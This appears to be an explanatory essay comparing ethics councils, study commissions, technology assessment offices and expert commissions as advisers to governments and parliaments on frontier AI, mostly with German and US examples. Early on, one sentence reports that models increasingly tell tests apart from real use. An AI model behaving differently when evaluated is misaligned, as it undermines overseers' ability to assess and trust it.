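# Standing councils, temporary commissions and technology assessment offices as advisers on frontier AI

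## What advisory bodies do and how their design varies

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a small number of companies build. Governments and parliaments have to decide what those companies may do, what they must disclose and who is liable when a model causes harm. Few officials can judge the technical questions alone, so they turn to advisory bodies, which a government or parliament appoints to inform it or to recommend a course of action. These bodies have no power to make binding decisions. Some are permanent councils, while others write one report and dissolve.

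### The information gap

Developers know which data went into a model, which safety problems came up while they built it and how it did on internal tests. They keep much of this private, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*, a research survey reviewed by experts from over 30 countries and international organisations. They have legitimate reasons for some of this secrecy, such as protecting intellectual property or keeping models secure. Leading companies also run internal systems more capable than any they offer to the public, so outside researchers may be studying a model that its developer has already surpassed. Universities cannot afford to rebuild a model to check it. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and expect the largest training runs to pass $1 billion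 by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year.

Even developers cannot reliably explain why a model gives a particular answer, and tests before release are a poor guide to how it will behave afterwards, partly because models increasingly distinguish tests from actual use. Disclosure by companies would therefore fill only some of the gaps in what an advisory body knows. The body can do useful work on open scientific questions with published research alone, but it needs access, granted by law or offered by the company, to learn what a company knows and withholds. China, the European Union and the United States have all begun to introduce measures such as safety disclosures, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but these are too recent for anyone to judge how much they help.

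A legislature without its own advisers gets advice from outside. In the US Congress, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*, briefings sponsored by AI companies fill the gap, and many of the people who understand the technology best already work for the firms with the most at stake. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told the outlet that congressional staff come to him knowing only that their boss wants to do something on AI. Meanwhile, legislators in 48 US states have introduced 1,346 bills on AI this year.

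### What counts as an advisory body

An advisory body's recommendations, unlike a regulator's orders, are not legally binding. Government institutes that test models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, produce new evidence by examining the systems themselves, while an advisory body mostly weighs evidence from others. Few people have the skills for this testing, so the UK has exempted the institute from the usual civil service pay limits to hire them. A company's own board or safety committee may include distinguished outsiders, but it serves the company, and the state neither appoints it nor sets its task.

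The boundaries between these bodies are not always clear. The AI Security Institute helps to run the secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report*. That report's expert panel gives only technical feedback, and the report makes no policy recommendations, so it sits at the far "inform" end of the range of advisory bodies.

Any new council also joins many other sources of advice, and a ministry that dislikes one source's answer can usually find a different one elsewhere. *Science, Policy, and Advice. Lasting Tensions in a Symbiotic Relationship* (Pichler, König and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on "policy advisory systems", a term for all the sources of advice around a government, which often work in parallel and may compete.

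### Four kinds of body

An ethics council is a standing body, meaning it has no end date and continues as its members change. Its members, usually scholars and public figures, issue opinions on moral questions that science and technology raise. One example is the German Ethics Council, which has 26 members and focuses on the life sciences.

A parliamentary study commission brings legislators and outside experts together for a limited time to prepare decisions on a broad subject. In Germany it is called an *Enquete-Kommission*, and the Bundestag, the federal parliament, had one on artificial intelligence from 2018 to 2020. The experts are members of the commission, not witnesses.

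A technology assessment office has staff who study the likely consequences of technologies and set out policy options for a parliament. The US Congress created the first, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), in 1972. Its German counterpart, known as the TAB, dates from 1990. The TAB's recent work includes a brief by König (2026), in *KIxBio*, on what combining AI and biotechnology means for the spread of biological weapons.

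An expert commission is a temporary body set up by a government or a statute and made up mostly of outside experts or officials. For example, Congress created the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018, and it closed in 2021 after delivering its final report.

### The choices behind a mandate

An advisory body's mandate is its written task, powers and duration. Two bodies with similar names can have quite different mandates.

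Some advisory bodies combine permanent and temporary features. The TAB, the Bundestag's technology assessment office, is a permanent service to parliament, but the Bundestag puts its operation out to tender every five years. The same research institute, part of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has run it since 1990, according to Grunwald (2026) in *Science Advice to Parliaments*. Grunwald heads the office, so this is an insider's account.

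Appointment rules determine which politicians have a stake in an advisory body. The Bundestag proposes half the members of the German Ethics Council, and the federal government proposes the other half. Study commissions follow party strength more closely. Under the Bundestag's rules of procedure, as published last October in Germany's law gazette (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2025), the parliamentary groups try to agree on the members. If they fail, each group names members in proportion to its size. The OTA's oversight board instead had equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats, whichever party held the majority.

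Advisory bodies differ in who may sit on them and whom members represent. The German Ethics Council excludes members of parliaments and governments, whereas a study commission includes legislators by design. Pichler and colleagues distinguish personal membership, where people sit because of what they know, from institutional membership, where they represent a university, union or industry association. On frontier AI, industry representatives bring knowledge that may be unavailable elsewhere, but they also have an interest in the outcome.

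Advisory bodies also differ in who sets their agenda. The German Ethics Council picks its own topics, so it can raise a matter that no minister wants raised, though the government and parliament may also request an opinion. A Bundestag committee decides what the TAB studies, which makes unwelcome topics less likely but means that somebody in parliament has asked for the answer.

Permanent staff matter because members of councils and commissions generally have other jobs. Staff find the literature, draft the text and remember what the body concluded last time. Pichler and colleagues argue that budget and staff give a body more freedom to act, and so more independence in practice, as opposed to on paper.

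The biggest difference between frontier AI and the subjects these bodies were designed for is the role of confidential information. Members of the German Ethics Council must keep secret whatever they receive in confidence, but the Act that created the council gives it no right to demand information, so the promise of secrecy helps only if a company is willing to share it. The Bundestag's rule on study commissions contains no right to demand information either.

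People will tell an advisory body less if it must publish everything. The German Ethics Council must publish its opinions, and when members disagree, it lists their names under the positions they chose. The Office of Technology Assessment gave full reports to the committees that had requested them and made summaries available to all members of Congress.

The last design feature is the duty to respond, which requires a government or agency to answer advice publicly, by accepting it or explaining its refusal. German law imposes no such duty for the Ethics Council's opinions, which go to government and parliament "for their information". A study commission is in a slightly stronger position because it must report early enough for the Bundestag to hold a debate before the parliamentary term ends, but the debate does not oblige any minister to act.

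The first three columns of the table mainly follow German arrangements. The fourth is looser because each expert commission has its own founding text.

| Design choice | Ethics council | Parliamentary study commission | Technology assessment office | Expert commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | No end date; members serve four-year terms | Report due before the parliamentary term ends | No end date; operating contract runs five years | Ends on delivery or on a fixed date |
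| Who appoints | President of parliament, on proposals from parliament and government | Parliamentary groups name members; president of parliament appoints | Parliament selects the operator | Government, or office-holders named in the statute |
| Who sits | Scholars and public figures, no serving politicians | Legislators and outside experts | Staff analysts, with outside contractors | Mainly outside experts or officials |
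| Who sets the agenda | The council; government or parliament may request a topic | The motion that creates it | A parliamentary committee | The founding order or statute |
| Permanent staff | Yes, an administrative office | No, support lasts as long as the commission | Yes, and they do much of the work | No, a secretariat for the duration |
| Confidential information | May receive it, cannot demand it | Closed sessions possible, no special right to company records | Depends on what others share | Depends on the founding text; members may hold security clearances |
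| Publication | Mandatory, with dissents | Report to parliament | Report to the committee, usually public afterwards | Usually public, sometimes with a secret part |
| Duty to respond | None | None; time for a debate | None | Only if the founding text creates one |

### One request, four routes

Suppose a parliament wants to know whether developers should need prior approval to train a model using more than a certain amount of computing power. Some existing rules use such thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties. But Bengio and colleagues point out that developers can now also improve results by letting a finished model use more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not capture. Each kind of advisory body would have to deal with this problem, and would approach it differently. The descriptions of the first three below assume German procedure.

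An ethics council would take up the subject at the request of the government or parliament, or on its own initiative. Its office would first ask members about any interests they had in the matter, such as shares in an AI company. A working group, perhaps with invited engineers, would draft an opinion and bring it to the monthly plenary until a majority adopted it. The opinion would probably focus on who may expose the public to a risk and what justifies restricting research before any harm has occurred. It would be less likely to give a specific figure. The council would send the opinion to the government and parliament, then publish it with any dissents.

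A quarter of the Bundestag's members can force it to set up a study commission, so the opposition could start the inquiry against the majority's wishes. The motion would have to state the commission's task. Naming members would take some time, and hearings and drafting would take longer. The result would show which parties could accept an approval scheme and on what terms, which none of the other bodies can establish. If the commission could not finish before the election, it would submit an interim report, which the Bundestag would use to decide whether the work should continue.

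A technology assessment office would first have to get the approval question into its work programme. In July 2026, the TAB reported that parliamentary groups and specialist committees had submitted around 50 proposals for its latest programme after a call in the spring. The responsible committee approved the programme on 24 June, with three full projects and nine shorter studies, one of them on AI agents, to run one after another until the end of 2027. If such a programme included the approval question, the office would commission outside experts by tender and combine their findings. Its report would probably compare prior approval with a duty to notify the authorities, or with a trigger based on what a model can do, and set out the consequences of each for legislators to decide.

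An order or statute would set an expert commission's question, members and deadline. Its founders could appoint people with security clearances so that it could see secret material, and could require companies to cooperate if a statute gave them that power. The commission would hire a secretariat, take evidence and deliver a recommendation, possibly with draft legislation. It would then dissolve, so it could not advise on how to respond if developers found a way around a threshold it had recommended six months later.

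### Where the disagreement lies

Supporters of each design claim that it changes decisions, but this is hard to establish. Pichler and colleagues note that some contributors to their collection on science advice ask whether governments take up the advice, but that none reaches a definite answer. Speed is just as contentious, because the best models improve noticeably from month to month while major laws take years. Three of the four routes above could easily take a year before anyone drafted legislation.

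Expertise and independence are hard to combine, since the people who know frontier models best tend to work for the companies that build them. Greater independence does not always bring more influence. In the cases Pichler and colleagues compare, Austria's research councils gained impact when they acquired their own staff, budget and legal standing, while Spain's council lost impact as it became more independent of government. Pichler and colleagues suspect that too much or too little independence can make a council irrelevant, but say their cases do not prove it.

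A standing mandate does not guarantee future funding. The OTA had no end date, but Congress closed it in 1995, after a change of majority.

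## The case for standing ethics councils

Chancellor Gerhard Schröder formed Germany's first national ethics council in 2001, with 25 members, to give guidance on ethical questions in the life sciences. Stafford reported in *German ethics council under fire* that leading opposition politicians wanted ethics advice anchored in parliament rather than under the chancellor. The German Ethics Council later replaced it under an Act of 2007, and parliament and the government now each propose half the members. Supporters of standing ethics councils can cite this council's legal independence, permanent office and 400-page opinion on AI.

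### How the German Ethics Council works

Under its founding Act, the German Ethics Council's tasks are to inform the public and encourage debate, to write opinions and recommendations for politicians, and to work with ethics councils abroad (German Ethics Council, 2007). It must also hold at least one public event a year and send parliament and government a yearly report on its work and on the state of public debate.

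Together, the 26 members must cover scientific, medical, theological, philosophical, ethical, social, economic and legal questions, and the Act calls for a range of ethical approaches. Members serve four years and may be reappointed once. If a member leaves early, the side that proposed them proposes a successor, who starts a new four-year term, so terms overlap. In 2024, 21 people began a first or second term and four continued existing terms, according to the German Ethics Council (2024). One seat stayed empty because the Bundestag had rejected the nominee of the far-right AfD. Members receive an expense allowance, not a salary, and the office reports to the council's chair.

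Under the German Ethics Council's rules of procedure (2025), the working groups that draft opinions meet behind closed doors and may commission outside reports. A group's spokesperson presents the draft to the full council, which must discuss it aloud before voting. The published opinion normally names the members who support each rival position but does not name those who abstain. The council expects members who plan to contradict the majority in the media to raise their disagreement first within the council and in the opinion. For urgent matters, the council can issue an "ad hoc recommendation" by a shorter procedure, which needs the approval of a majority of all members.

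The German Ethics Council wrote its opinion on AI, *Humans and Machines*, after the president of the Bundestag asked it in October 2020 to examine the relationship between humans and machines. The Bundestag had already set up two study commissions, one on AI and one on vocational training in the digital age. According to the opinion's project page, the president wanted a more fundamental basis for the political debate.

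At a public hearing in February 2021, four AI researchers briefed the German Ethics Council on the state of the technology and where it was heading. The acknowledgements in the full German text of the council's opinion, *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), also name specialists on AI in schools and in medical diagnosis, and outsiders who helped with the passages on law and computer science. One member stayed with the working group as an outsider after his term on the council ended. The council published the opinion on 20 March 2023, after more than two years of deliberation, as it noted in its *Infobrief* (2023).

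### The 2023 opinion on humans and machines

The German Ethics Council's central question in the English summary of *Humans and Machines* (2023) is whether AI expands or diminishes human authorship, meaning people's capacity to originate their own actions. The council treats this capacity as the basis of autonomy.

The council defines action strictly as something done on purpose and under control. It argues that software has no intentions of its own, so software does not act and cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. Responsibility therefore stays with the people behind a system in their various roles, even when nobody can fully explain its output.

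Part of this reasoning is controversial. Functionalists in the philosophy of mind hold that what makes something a mental state is the role it plays, whether in a computer or a brain. The council rejects functionalism because it thinks human reason depends on having a body and a life among other people. But a government could accept the practical conclusion without taking a side, since it can hold people liable for what an AI system does whether or not machines think.

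The council's test is whether giving a machine a task that people used to do expands, diminishes or replaces human action. Replacement is a deliberate choice, but diminishment can happen unnoticed, for example through automation bias, the tendency to trust a computed result more readily than a human one. The answer may also differ from person to person. Software that estimates the risk to a child can help a social worker correct a mistaken hunch, but if the software is biased and the social worker follows it without checking, the family may lose support or opportunities. The test therefore has to cover everyone the system affects.

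The council applied it to medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. Its recommendations include nine for medicine, nine for administration and ten for communication, and they vary in how much they ask of anyone:

- In medicine, if careful studies show that an AI application outperforms conventional treatment, all the patients concerned should have access to it. Clinicians should receive further training so that they do not lose skills they no longer use every day.
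- In administration, the state should examine whether officials ought to justify following an algorithm's recommendation, as opposed to justifying a departure from it.
- In communication, platforms should not be able to refuse data to independent researchers with a blanket appeal to trade secrets. The council also wanted Europe to consider a public alternative to commercial social media.

The recommendation on researchers' access is the most relevant to frontier AI, because AI developers also keep much of what they know private. But the council made it for social media and online platforms, so a law that followed it exactly would not give researchers access to an AI developer's test results.

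### General-purpose models

The German Ethics Council was finishing its opinion as ChatGPT became popular. In an accompanying leaflet, *Mensch und Maschine* (2023), the council called the chatbot's texts partly impressive and partly absurd, and thought its poetry could still improve. The opinion's category for such systems is "broad" AI, which works across domains. It differs in degree from "narrow" AI, which does specific tasks in one domain. "Strong" AI, with mental states and insight of its own, would be different in kind.

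All four fields in the opinion involve the use of AI, not the development of general-purpose models. Advice about use can stay relevant as models change, since a doctor must still check a diagnosis when a better model comes out. It is less helpful for risks that a developer creates before anyone has chosen a use. The closest of the opinion's ten cross-cutting themes covers secondary use and misuse, but a government deciding whether a company may release a model would have to work out most of the answer itself.

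In its *Jahresbericht 2023*, the German Ethics Council called AI a continuing theme of its work. In June 2024 it followed up the opinion with a 90-minute online event on AI-generated images and their political effects in an election year (German Ethics Council, 2024). The event again concerned a use of the technology.

France has addressed AI models more directly. In 2023, at a minister's request, a pilot digital ethics committee that had worked under the national bioethics committee since 2019 issued an opinion on generative AI. The government replaced the pilot with a permanent committee the following year. France thus has two standing councils to Germany's one, and digital questions do not have to compete with medical ones for a place on the digital committee's agenda.

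### What advisers and officials report

*Ethics-policy advisory ecosystems* by Pykett, Antanavičiūte and colleagues (2026) examines how councils fit into a government's wider system of advice. They chose three similar democracies that organise ethics advice differently. Germany has a central council, the UK has many scattered committees and Australia relies on informal networks. In 2024 they interviewed the 60 people who replied, from lists of 182 potential interviewees. Each had either given ethics advice to government or sought it as a civil servant. Four researchers coded the transcripts, using some categories from earlier research and others that emerged from the interviews. They grouped the results under three "capacities" that a country's ethics advice needs.

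Operative capacity is the ability to coordinate different levels of government and different values. British interviewees complained of too many bodies, and one described "an ecosystem with nobody in command". The same adviser thought appointments came mostly through "accidental networking". A German civil servant preferred a recognised council at the centre because it could write about big data and health in general terms, and the expert council on health care could then work out what this meant in practice. But German officials said ministries working separately made it hard to coordinate on ethical questions.

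Pykett and colleagues use "discursive capacity" to mean the ability to bring different kinds of ethical expertise into public reasoning. Their interviewees disagreed about what an ethical question was. An Australian civil servant who dealt with scientists, social scientists and AI specialists said they often had very little in common. Some advisers thought their job was to set out the values at stake and leave the choice to people with a democratic mandate.

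Adaptive capacity means being prepared for an uncertain future, both before and during a crisis. Germany looked weaker on this. One adviser thought it always took "a bit of a shock moment" before anyone saw an issue as ethical, and the researchers found no concerted foresight work of the kind they knew from the UK. Britain has had failures too. When its health service developed a contact-tracing app during the pandemic, it set up an ethics board for the project, but the developers did not build ethical deliberation into their daily decisions.

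The study is better at explaining how ethics advice goes wrong than at showing which country does it best. Two thirds of the people on the lists did not take part, and those who did were insiders. Pykett and colleagues offer the capacities as starting criteria for comparison, but they did not score the three countries or test whether more capacity leads to better policy.

### Why have a permanent council?

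The argument for permanent councils starts from the claim that the same value questions recur, such as who is responsible for a decision that a machine prepared and when the state may sort people by statistics. The German Ethics Council dealt with related questions in its opinions on big data in health (2017) and on robots in care (2020), and in 2023 it applied its earlier idea of "data sovereignty" to medical data and online advertising. Technical evidence alone cannot answer such questions. An Australian adviser told Pykett and colleagues that governments claimed to be "following the science" early in the pandemic when they had also decided to put preventing deaths ahead of the economy. The adviser thought this hurt them politically two years later.

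When a temporary commission dissolves, its report remains, but nobody has the job of applying it to the next technology. This is a good reason to give value questions to a permanent body, but a weaker reason to make that body a council, because council members leave too, in Germany after eight years at most. A council's continuity comes mostly from overlapping terms, its support office and its published opinions, and a technology assessment office could provide much of the same continuity.

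Supporters also claim that a standing council builds trust over time. A new commission has to persuade people that it is competent and that nobody has rigged it, whereas a council has a record that politicians can check. They can see how it argued last time, whether it published its disagreements and whether it ever told the government something inconvenient. If this is right, a government benefits from having a council in place before a crisis, when it would be too late to build a record.

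Germany's experience offers some support. Critics dismissed the 2001 council as the chancellor's puppet, but Pykett and colleagues think its later development does not support that charge. However, parliament had changed the appointment rules in the meantime, so time alone may not explain that development.

A long record also gives opponents more to object to. The Giordano Bruno Stiftung, a secular campaign group, complained in *The Failure of the German Ethics Council* (2020) that church interests were over-represented and that most members had backed a law on assisted dying that turned out to be unconstitutional. In January 2025 a council member urged researchers to study why the public increasingly questions "elite discourses" such as the council's.

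Temporary groups can earn trust as well. Matthias Kaiser, a philosopher at the University of Bergen, describes one in the newsletter of EurSafe (2026), a European society for agricultural and food ethics. Norway had to decide what to do about a sunken German submarine with 67 tons of mercury on board, and a coastal agency wanted to bury it under sand and concrete. The university formed a three-person task force. Its members would have preferred to raise the wreck, but they told parliament only that the advice it had received was biased and incomplete. Members of parliament listened, and the ministry ordered new studies. Kaiser thinks this worked because the group questioned the evidence and left the conclusion to politicians. The task force had no reputation of its own, though the university's presumably helped.

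Trust in a council therefore seems to depend on how it behaves and who appoints it, and to grow with time only if both are sound. Pykett and colleagues did not interview the public, so their study cannot show whether trust in the German council has grown.

Finally, a council that sets its own agenda can raise subjects that ministers would prefer to avoid. Councils differ in their legal freedom to do this. The European Group on Ethics, which advises the European Commission, may also propose topics, but it must agree its work programme with the responsible Commission department (Donnelly, Farrell and colleagues, *The Capacious Companion*, 2025). The German Ethics Council needs nobody's agreement, and it does take on divisive subjects. Its *Jahresbericht 2024* reports that reactions to its opinion on climate justice ranged from euphoric approval to rejection.

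A council's freedom to choose its own subjects has mattered less on AI so far, since the main opinion answered a request from the Bundestag's president. The adviser who spoke of a "shock moment" also suggests that a council may not raise a subject early even when it is free to. For frontier AI, the benefit of this freedom would depend on members noticing problems before they make the news.

### Objections and replies

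Critics can say that philosophers, theologians and lawyers do not know enough about AI to advise on it, and the Act's list of subjects includes "scientific" concerns but does not mention computing. However, the council has had members who work on technology. Armin Grunwald, the head of the TAB, was on the council that wrote the AI opinion, as Euro Security noted, and the members since 2024 include Aldo Faisal, who researches AI in medicine. The hearings filled other gaps in the council's knowledge. A council also needs less technical knowledge to judge who should bear a risk than to estimate how large the risk is.

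This reply works for an opinion on AI in hospitals or schools, where most of the relevant research is public, but less well for frontier models, because outside experts cannot give a council information that a company has not disclosed.

Andreas Bachmann and Ariane Willemsen, two ethicists in the Swiss federal administration, argue in the EurSafe newsletter that ministries should employ their own ethicists instead of relying on outside advice, because academic ethics is too far from the daily work of government and too slow for its deadlines. They are defending their own profession, but they have a point about drafting regulations, which raises questions of value week after week. In-house ethicists could not easily replace a council, though, because they work for the ministry and cannot freely publish what they think the public should know. Interviewees in Australia also told Pykett and colleagues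 that embedding ethicists had become harder as the civil service lost capacity.

Vagueness is a more familiar complaint. In 2019 the European Commission presented ethics guidelines for AI written by a 52-member expert group. One member called the result a compromise he was not proud of, in a commentary that the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre republished as *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. That group was temporary, so permanence did not cause the vagueness, but a standing council could have the same trouble if it insisted on unanimity.

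When members of the German council could not agree on vaccination, they published the reasons for their disagreement, which Pykett and colleagues remark sets the council apart from Germany's usual search for consensus. Dissents make an opinion clearer, but they also let a minister quote whichever side suits the government. Some of the council's recommendations on AI are vague even though no member dissented. An official can tell whether the duty to give reasons has changed, as the council recommended. The council also recommended that privacy be "carefully weighed" against security in predictive policing, and it is harder to know when the state has done that.

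The head of a German AI association complained instead that the same opinion neglected the benefits of AI, especially for an economy short of skilled workers, according to Computer & Automation's *Ethics Council warns*. The criticism is fair about the economy, which was not one of the opinion's four fields, but it overlooks the recommendation that patients should get AI treatment when it is proven to be better.

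The most serious objection is that governments use councils for show. An Australian adviser told Pykett and colleagues about public bodies that appointed ethicists to "rubber-stamp" a project and earn a "gold ethics star". A British adviser warned of "ethics shopping", in which an organisation goes to the committees it already knows.

Germany's rules limit the government's control over its ethics council. The government proposes only half the members. It can request an opinion, but it cannot stop the council from taking up other topics or publishing its opinions. It can also ignore an opinion without giving a reason. A German civil servant told researchers that ministries take note of the council's advice and evaluate it, but have no obligation to follow it.

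Pykett and colleagues suspect that at least some committees face a direct trade-off between formal independence and influence on policy. Sweden has tried to get some of both. Its National Council on Medical Ethics, which the government set up in 1985, has 11 experts and a representative of each of the eight main political parties. Donnelly and colleagues report that a government review praised this mixture for giving the council a broader view of medical ethics. It also means that each of these parties has a representative who has heard the arguments before a bill reaches parliament. The drawback is that it brings party politics into the council, which the German Act tries to prevent by excluding serving politicians.

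## The case for technology assessment offices

Technology assessment offices separate the roles of politicians and experts, so that politicians choose the questions and analysts research the answers. On Sweden's ethics council, the two groups sit together. The US Congress developed the separate arrangement at its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA, 1972–1995), and several European parliaments adapted it. Supporters argue that a parliament without its own analysts has to rely on ministries and companies for technical information, even when it is trying to check what they do.

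### How the American office worked

According to Grunwald, Congress created the OTA for two reasons. Members had become more aware that new technology could do unexpected harm, and they were losing ground to the executive, which had plenty of money and staff and full access to scientific knowledge.

According to *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025), the OTA's board had three senators and three representatives from each party, which kept either party from controlling the office. The board set the research agenda and picked ten civilian experts to advise it.

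The OTA had 190 staff, about 120 of them researchers, and an annual budget of over $22 million. That made it ten to fifteen times bigger than the average European office, as Ganzevles, van Est and Nentwich estimated in *Embracing Variety* (2014). Even so, it hired outside contractors, often universities, to do much of the information gathering and first analysis. The staff then combined the results and worked out what they meant for Congress. Reviews, hearings and workshops accompanied the studies, and some of them included groups from outside science and politics. Duffany counts about 750 reports, most of them 100 to 300 pages long.

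A study of explosives shows how this worked in practice. In 1980, Congress was considering a bill to make manufacturers add chemical markers, called taggants, to commercial explosives so that police could trace a bomb from its debris. *It's Time to Bring Back Congress's Nerd Squad*, a New Republic article in favour of reviving the office, describes the dispute. Manufacturers told Congress that taggants would be expensive and would not work. Police forces, aviation officials and weapons engineers each had part of the evidence, and some of it conflicted. Nobody had settled whether the markers would survive an explosion or give investigators useful information.

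Congress asked the OTA to assess taggants, and its analysts relied mainly on existing knowledge. They found that taggants could help the police but raised real concerns about safety and cost. Their report set out Congress's options and the trade-offs of each, without choosing one. Congress then decided not to require taggants.

The manufacturers got the result they wanted, but The New Republic says that because of the study, lawmakers no longer had to take the manufacturers' word for it. This benefit is real but hard to prove, because Congress might have voted the same way without the report. Congressional staff did value the office. In a 1990 survey, half of the respondents called it "very" useful and none called it "not useful".

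### Germany's version

Germany's TAB has much the same tasks. The Bundestag's five-year contract with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology requires scientific independence and ideological neutrality, and makes the head of the office responsible for both. According to Grunwald, who heads the office, the institute's leadership cannot give him instructions in this role, so the institute cannot use the office to lobby for itself.

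The TAB's call for topics comes about every 18 months and has recently drawn 40 to 50 proposals for about 12 places. TAB staff sift the proposals by scientific and practical criteria and draft a programme. The Bundestag's research committee must then approve it by consensus, although parliaments normally decide by majority.

The consensus rule exists to protect the opposition. In Germany, the governing parties also have a majority on the committees, so if a simple majority could set the programme, they could leave out any subject likely to embarrass a minister. Under the consensus rule, they need the opposition's agreement. Since the committee approves a whole set of topics at once, a governing party that wants its own studies has a reason to accept some of the opposition's.

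Consensus has a drawback because the governing parties can withhold their agreement too, so the rule protects the opposition's share of the programme better than it protects any particular topic. An opposition that wanted a study of how a ministry uses AI, for example, might have to accept a narrower question. If it insisted on a specific inquiry, it would do better to force a study commission.

Grunwald credits the consensus rule with sparing the TAB the OTA's party-political trouble, because the TAB's studies are for the whole Bundestag. The Bundestag's unanimous approval of the latest operating mandate in 2023 fits his explanation, although an office that rarely caused controversy might get the same vote. Grunwald also reports that 60 to 80 per cent of committee members are new after each election and usually know nothing about the TAB, so its staff have to introduce it and build trust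 again. He adds that few members of the public have heard of it, and he suspects that balanced reports appeal less to journalists, who tend to prefer polarising statements.

### Closer to parliament or further away

Ganzevles and van Est (2012), in *TA Practices in Europe*, classify offices by how much parliament, government, science and wider society are involved in them. They group the German and British offices with the OTA because parliament and science share the main role in all three.

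In France, members of the Senate and the National Assembly lead the technology assessment office and are responsible for its work from beginning to end. This makes it more likely that some legislators will know the findings well and argue for them. But a reader from another party has to trust that the politicians in charge have reported the evidence fairly.

The Dutch Rathenau Institute has looser ties to parliament because it belongs to the Royal Academy of Sciences. Ganzevles and van Est found that all four groups were involved in it. According to earlier research that Ganzevles and colleagues reviewed, offices further from parliament generally involve more people and use a wider range of methods. For instance, they may organise public debates as well as write reports. The looser connection gives the Dutch institute more freedom, but a study that no committee requested may have fewer readers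 in parliament.

Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology is best known for its short briefing notes. A member can read one before a debate, which is unlikely with a report of several hundred pages, but a short note has less room to compare policies in detail. The TAB's standard product was originally the long report, but over the past ten years it has also added shorter formats for politicians who need information quickly.

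### An AI topic from request to report

The TAB has written more than 200 reports, including one on what ChatGPT means for education. Once a topic like this is in the programme, the TAB sometimes starts with a preliminary study to find out what researchers already know and which questions it could realistically answer. The Bundestag can then narrow the task. For a study of ChatGPT in education, it might have to decide whether to include universities and vocational training as well as schools, which are mainly the responsibility of the German states.

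For this topic, the TAB could commission outside computer scientists to report on what the software can do and education researchers to report on how it affects learning and exams. Its own staff then turn these reports into a single one for parliament. One member from each parliamentary group, called a rapporteur, keeps the committee and the office in touch throughout the project. The analysts usually also present their results in person to committees or to the parties' working groups.

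The project formally ends when the committee approves the report. Approval means only that the TAB has done what the Bundestag commissioned, and the political debate comes afterwards. A party can therefore accept that a study of chatbots in education is competent and still reject every option in it.

### Why parliaments want their own analysts

In the early 1980s, after debates on nuclear power, space and cable networks, the French parliament concluded that it could not evaluate the government's decisions on the direction of science and technology policy, and decided to create its own assessment office. The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) helped Congress evaluate a government plan in 1983, when the Reagan administration wanted to use more polygraphs to find out who was leaking classified information. Congress asked the OTA whether polygraphs worked. The OTA concluded that they could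 detect signs of stress but could not reliably show whether the cause was lying or some other anxiety. Congress imposed a temporary moratorium on the plan while it considered the evidence, as The New Republic recounts.

The same argument applies to companies. In a 2023 letter that mentioned the success of ChatGPT, House members argued that gaps in lawmakers' technical expertise made it easy for companies to take over the job of advising them (Office of Rep. Mark Takano, 2023). Takano, a California Democrat, has led the House effort to revive the OTA since 2019. AI companies can afford to make their case. According to Transformer, Anthropic and OpenAI spent a combined $6 million on lobbying in 2025, while Google spent $16.5 million and Meta $26 million, though Google and Meta also lobby on many other issues.

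The New Republic argues that Congress has plenty of advice on AI but lacks people who can sort through it. OpenAI wants mandatory national safety requirements, Anthropic has called for a slowdown and for independent evaluators inside companies, and Nvidia thinks slowing down is unnecessary. Before choosing between these positions, lawmakers need to know which factual claims are true, what remains uncertain and what each proposal would probably achieve.

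This is a strong argument for having analysts who work only for parliament. An office could compare the companies' claims with each other and with published research, and point out where they conflict. It would find a company's unpublished tests harder to assess than the OTA found polygraphs, because outsiders could study polygraphs themselves.

The need for such an office also depends on the political system. Kevin Kosar of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Transformer that civil servants do more of the policy work in parliamentary systems, whereas the US Congress has to write laws itself. In Germany, the opposition probably benefits most from having an office, since governing parties can ask their own ministers for help.

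### Are options enough?

Legislators with little time may want a recommendation rather than a list of options. A list also lets each party pick the option it already preferred. An expert commission that recommends one policy gives its readers something definite to support or reject.

Grunwald argues on democratic grounds for giving politicians a set of policy options rather than a single recommendation. Researchers can establish a policy's likely consequences, but choosing between policies depends on values and goals, and elected politicians are the ones with a mandate to make that choice. On this view, an analyst who calls one policy scientifically best presents a political choice as a technical one.

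An office also has a practical reason not to recommend policies. Some of the parties it serves will oppose any recommendation, and they may then stop trusting its research. A temporary commission can take that risk more easily because it does not need the same parties to cooperate with it on the next subject.

A report can reach a clear conclusion without making recommendations. The OTA's report on polygraphs did, and a member of Congress who read it needed no further advice to doubt the administration's plan. The same would be true of a finding that a popular safety test for AI models did not measure what its developers claimed.

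Analysts still influence the decision when they choose which options to include. A report on frontier AI that compared three kinds of licence but omitted a ban, or the option of doing nothing, would narrow the debate before any politician saw it. Grunwald accepts that nobody can strictly separate facts from values. He argues that analysts should disclose their assumptions and value judgements so that readers can follow the reasoning step by step. This helps a careful reader, but many members of parliament will see only the summary.

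Neutral presentation does not protect an office from political attack either, because politicians can resent a finding as much as a recommendation. Granger Morgan, a former OTA staff member, told Duffany that the OTA got into trouble partly because of its highly visible work on Reagan's missile defence programme.

For most decisions about frontier AI, a permanent office seems more useful when it sets out policy options than when it recommends one. Researchers disagree about how large the risks are, and a report can show which assumptions each option depends on. This works less well in an emergency, when a minister or committee chair may need an expert to say which option to take that day.

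### Do existing agencies already do the job?

Critics of the American office say that Congress has already replaced it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a science and technology (S&T) team in 2019. Between then and September 2025, it published close to 40 technology assessments, along with short explainers, including a two-page paper on AI agents. It also publishes a series on emerging technologies that could affect Americans within ten years. The GAO's chief scientist told Duffany that the team could meet "almost any congressional S&T need". Grunwald likewise describes the GAO as the new home of technology assessment for Congress.

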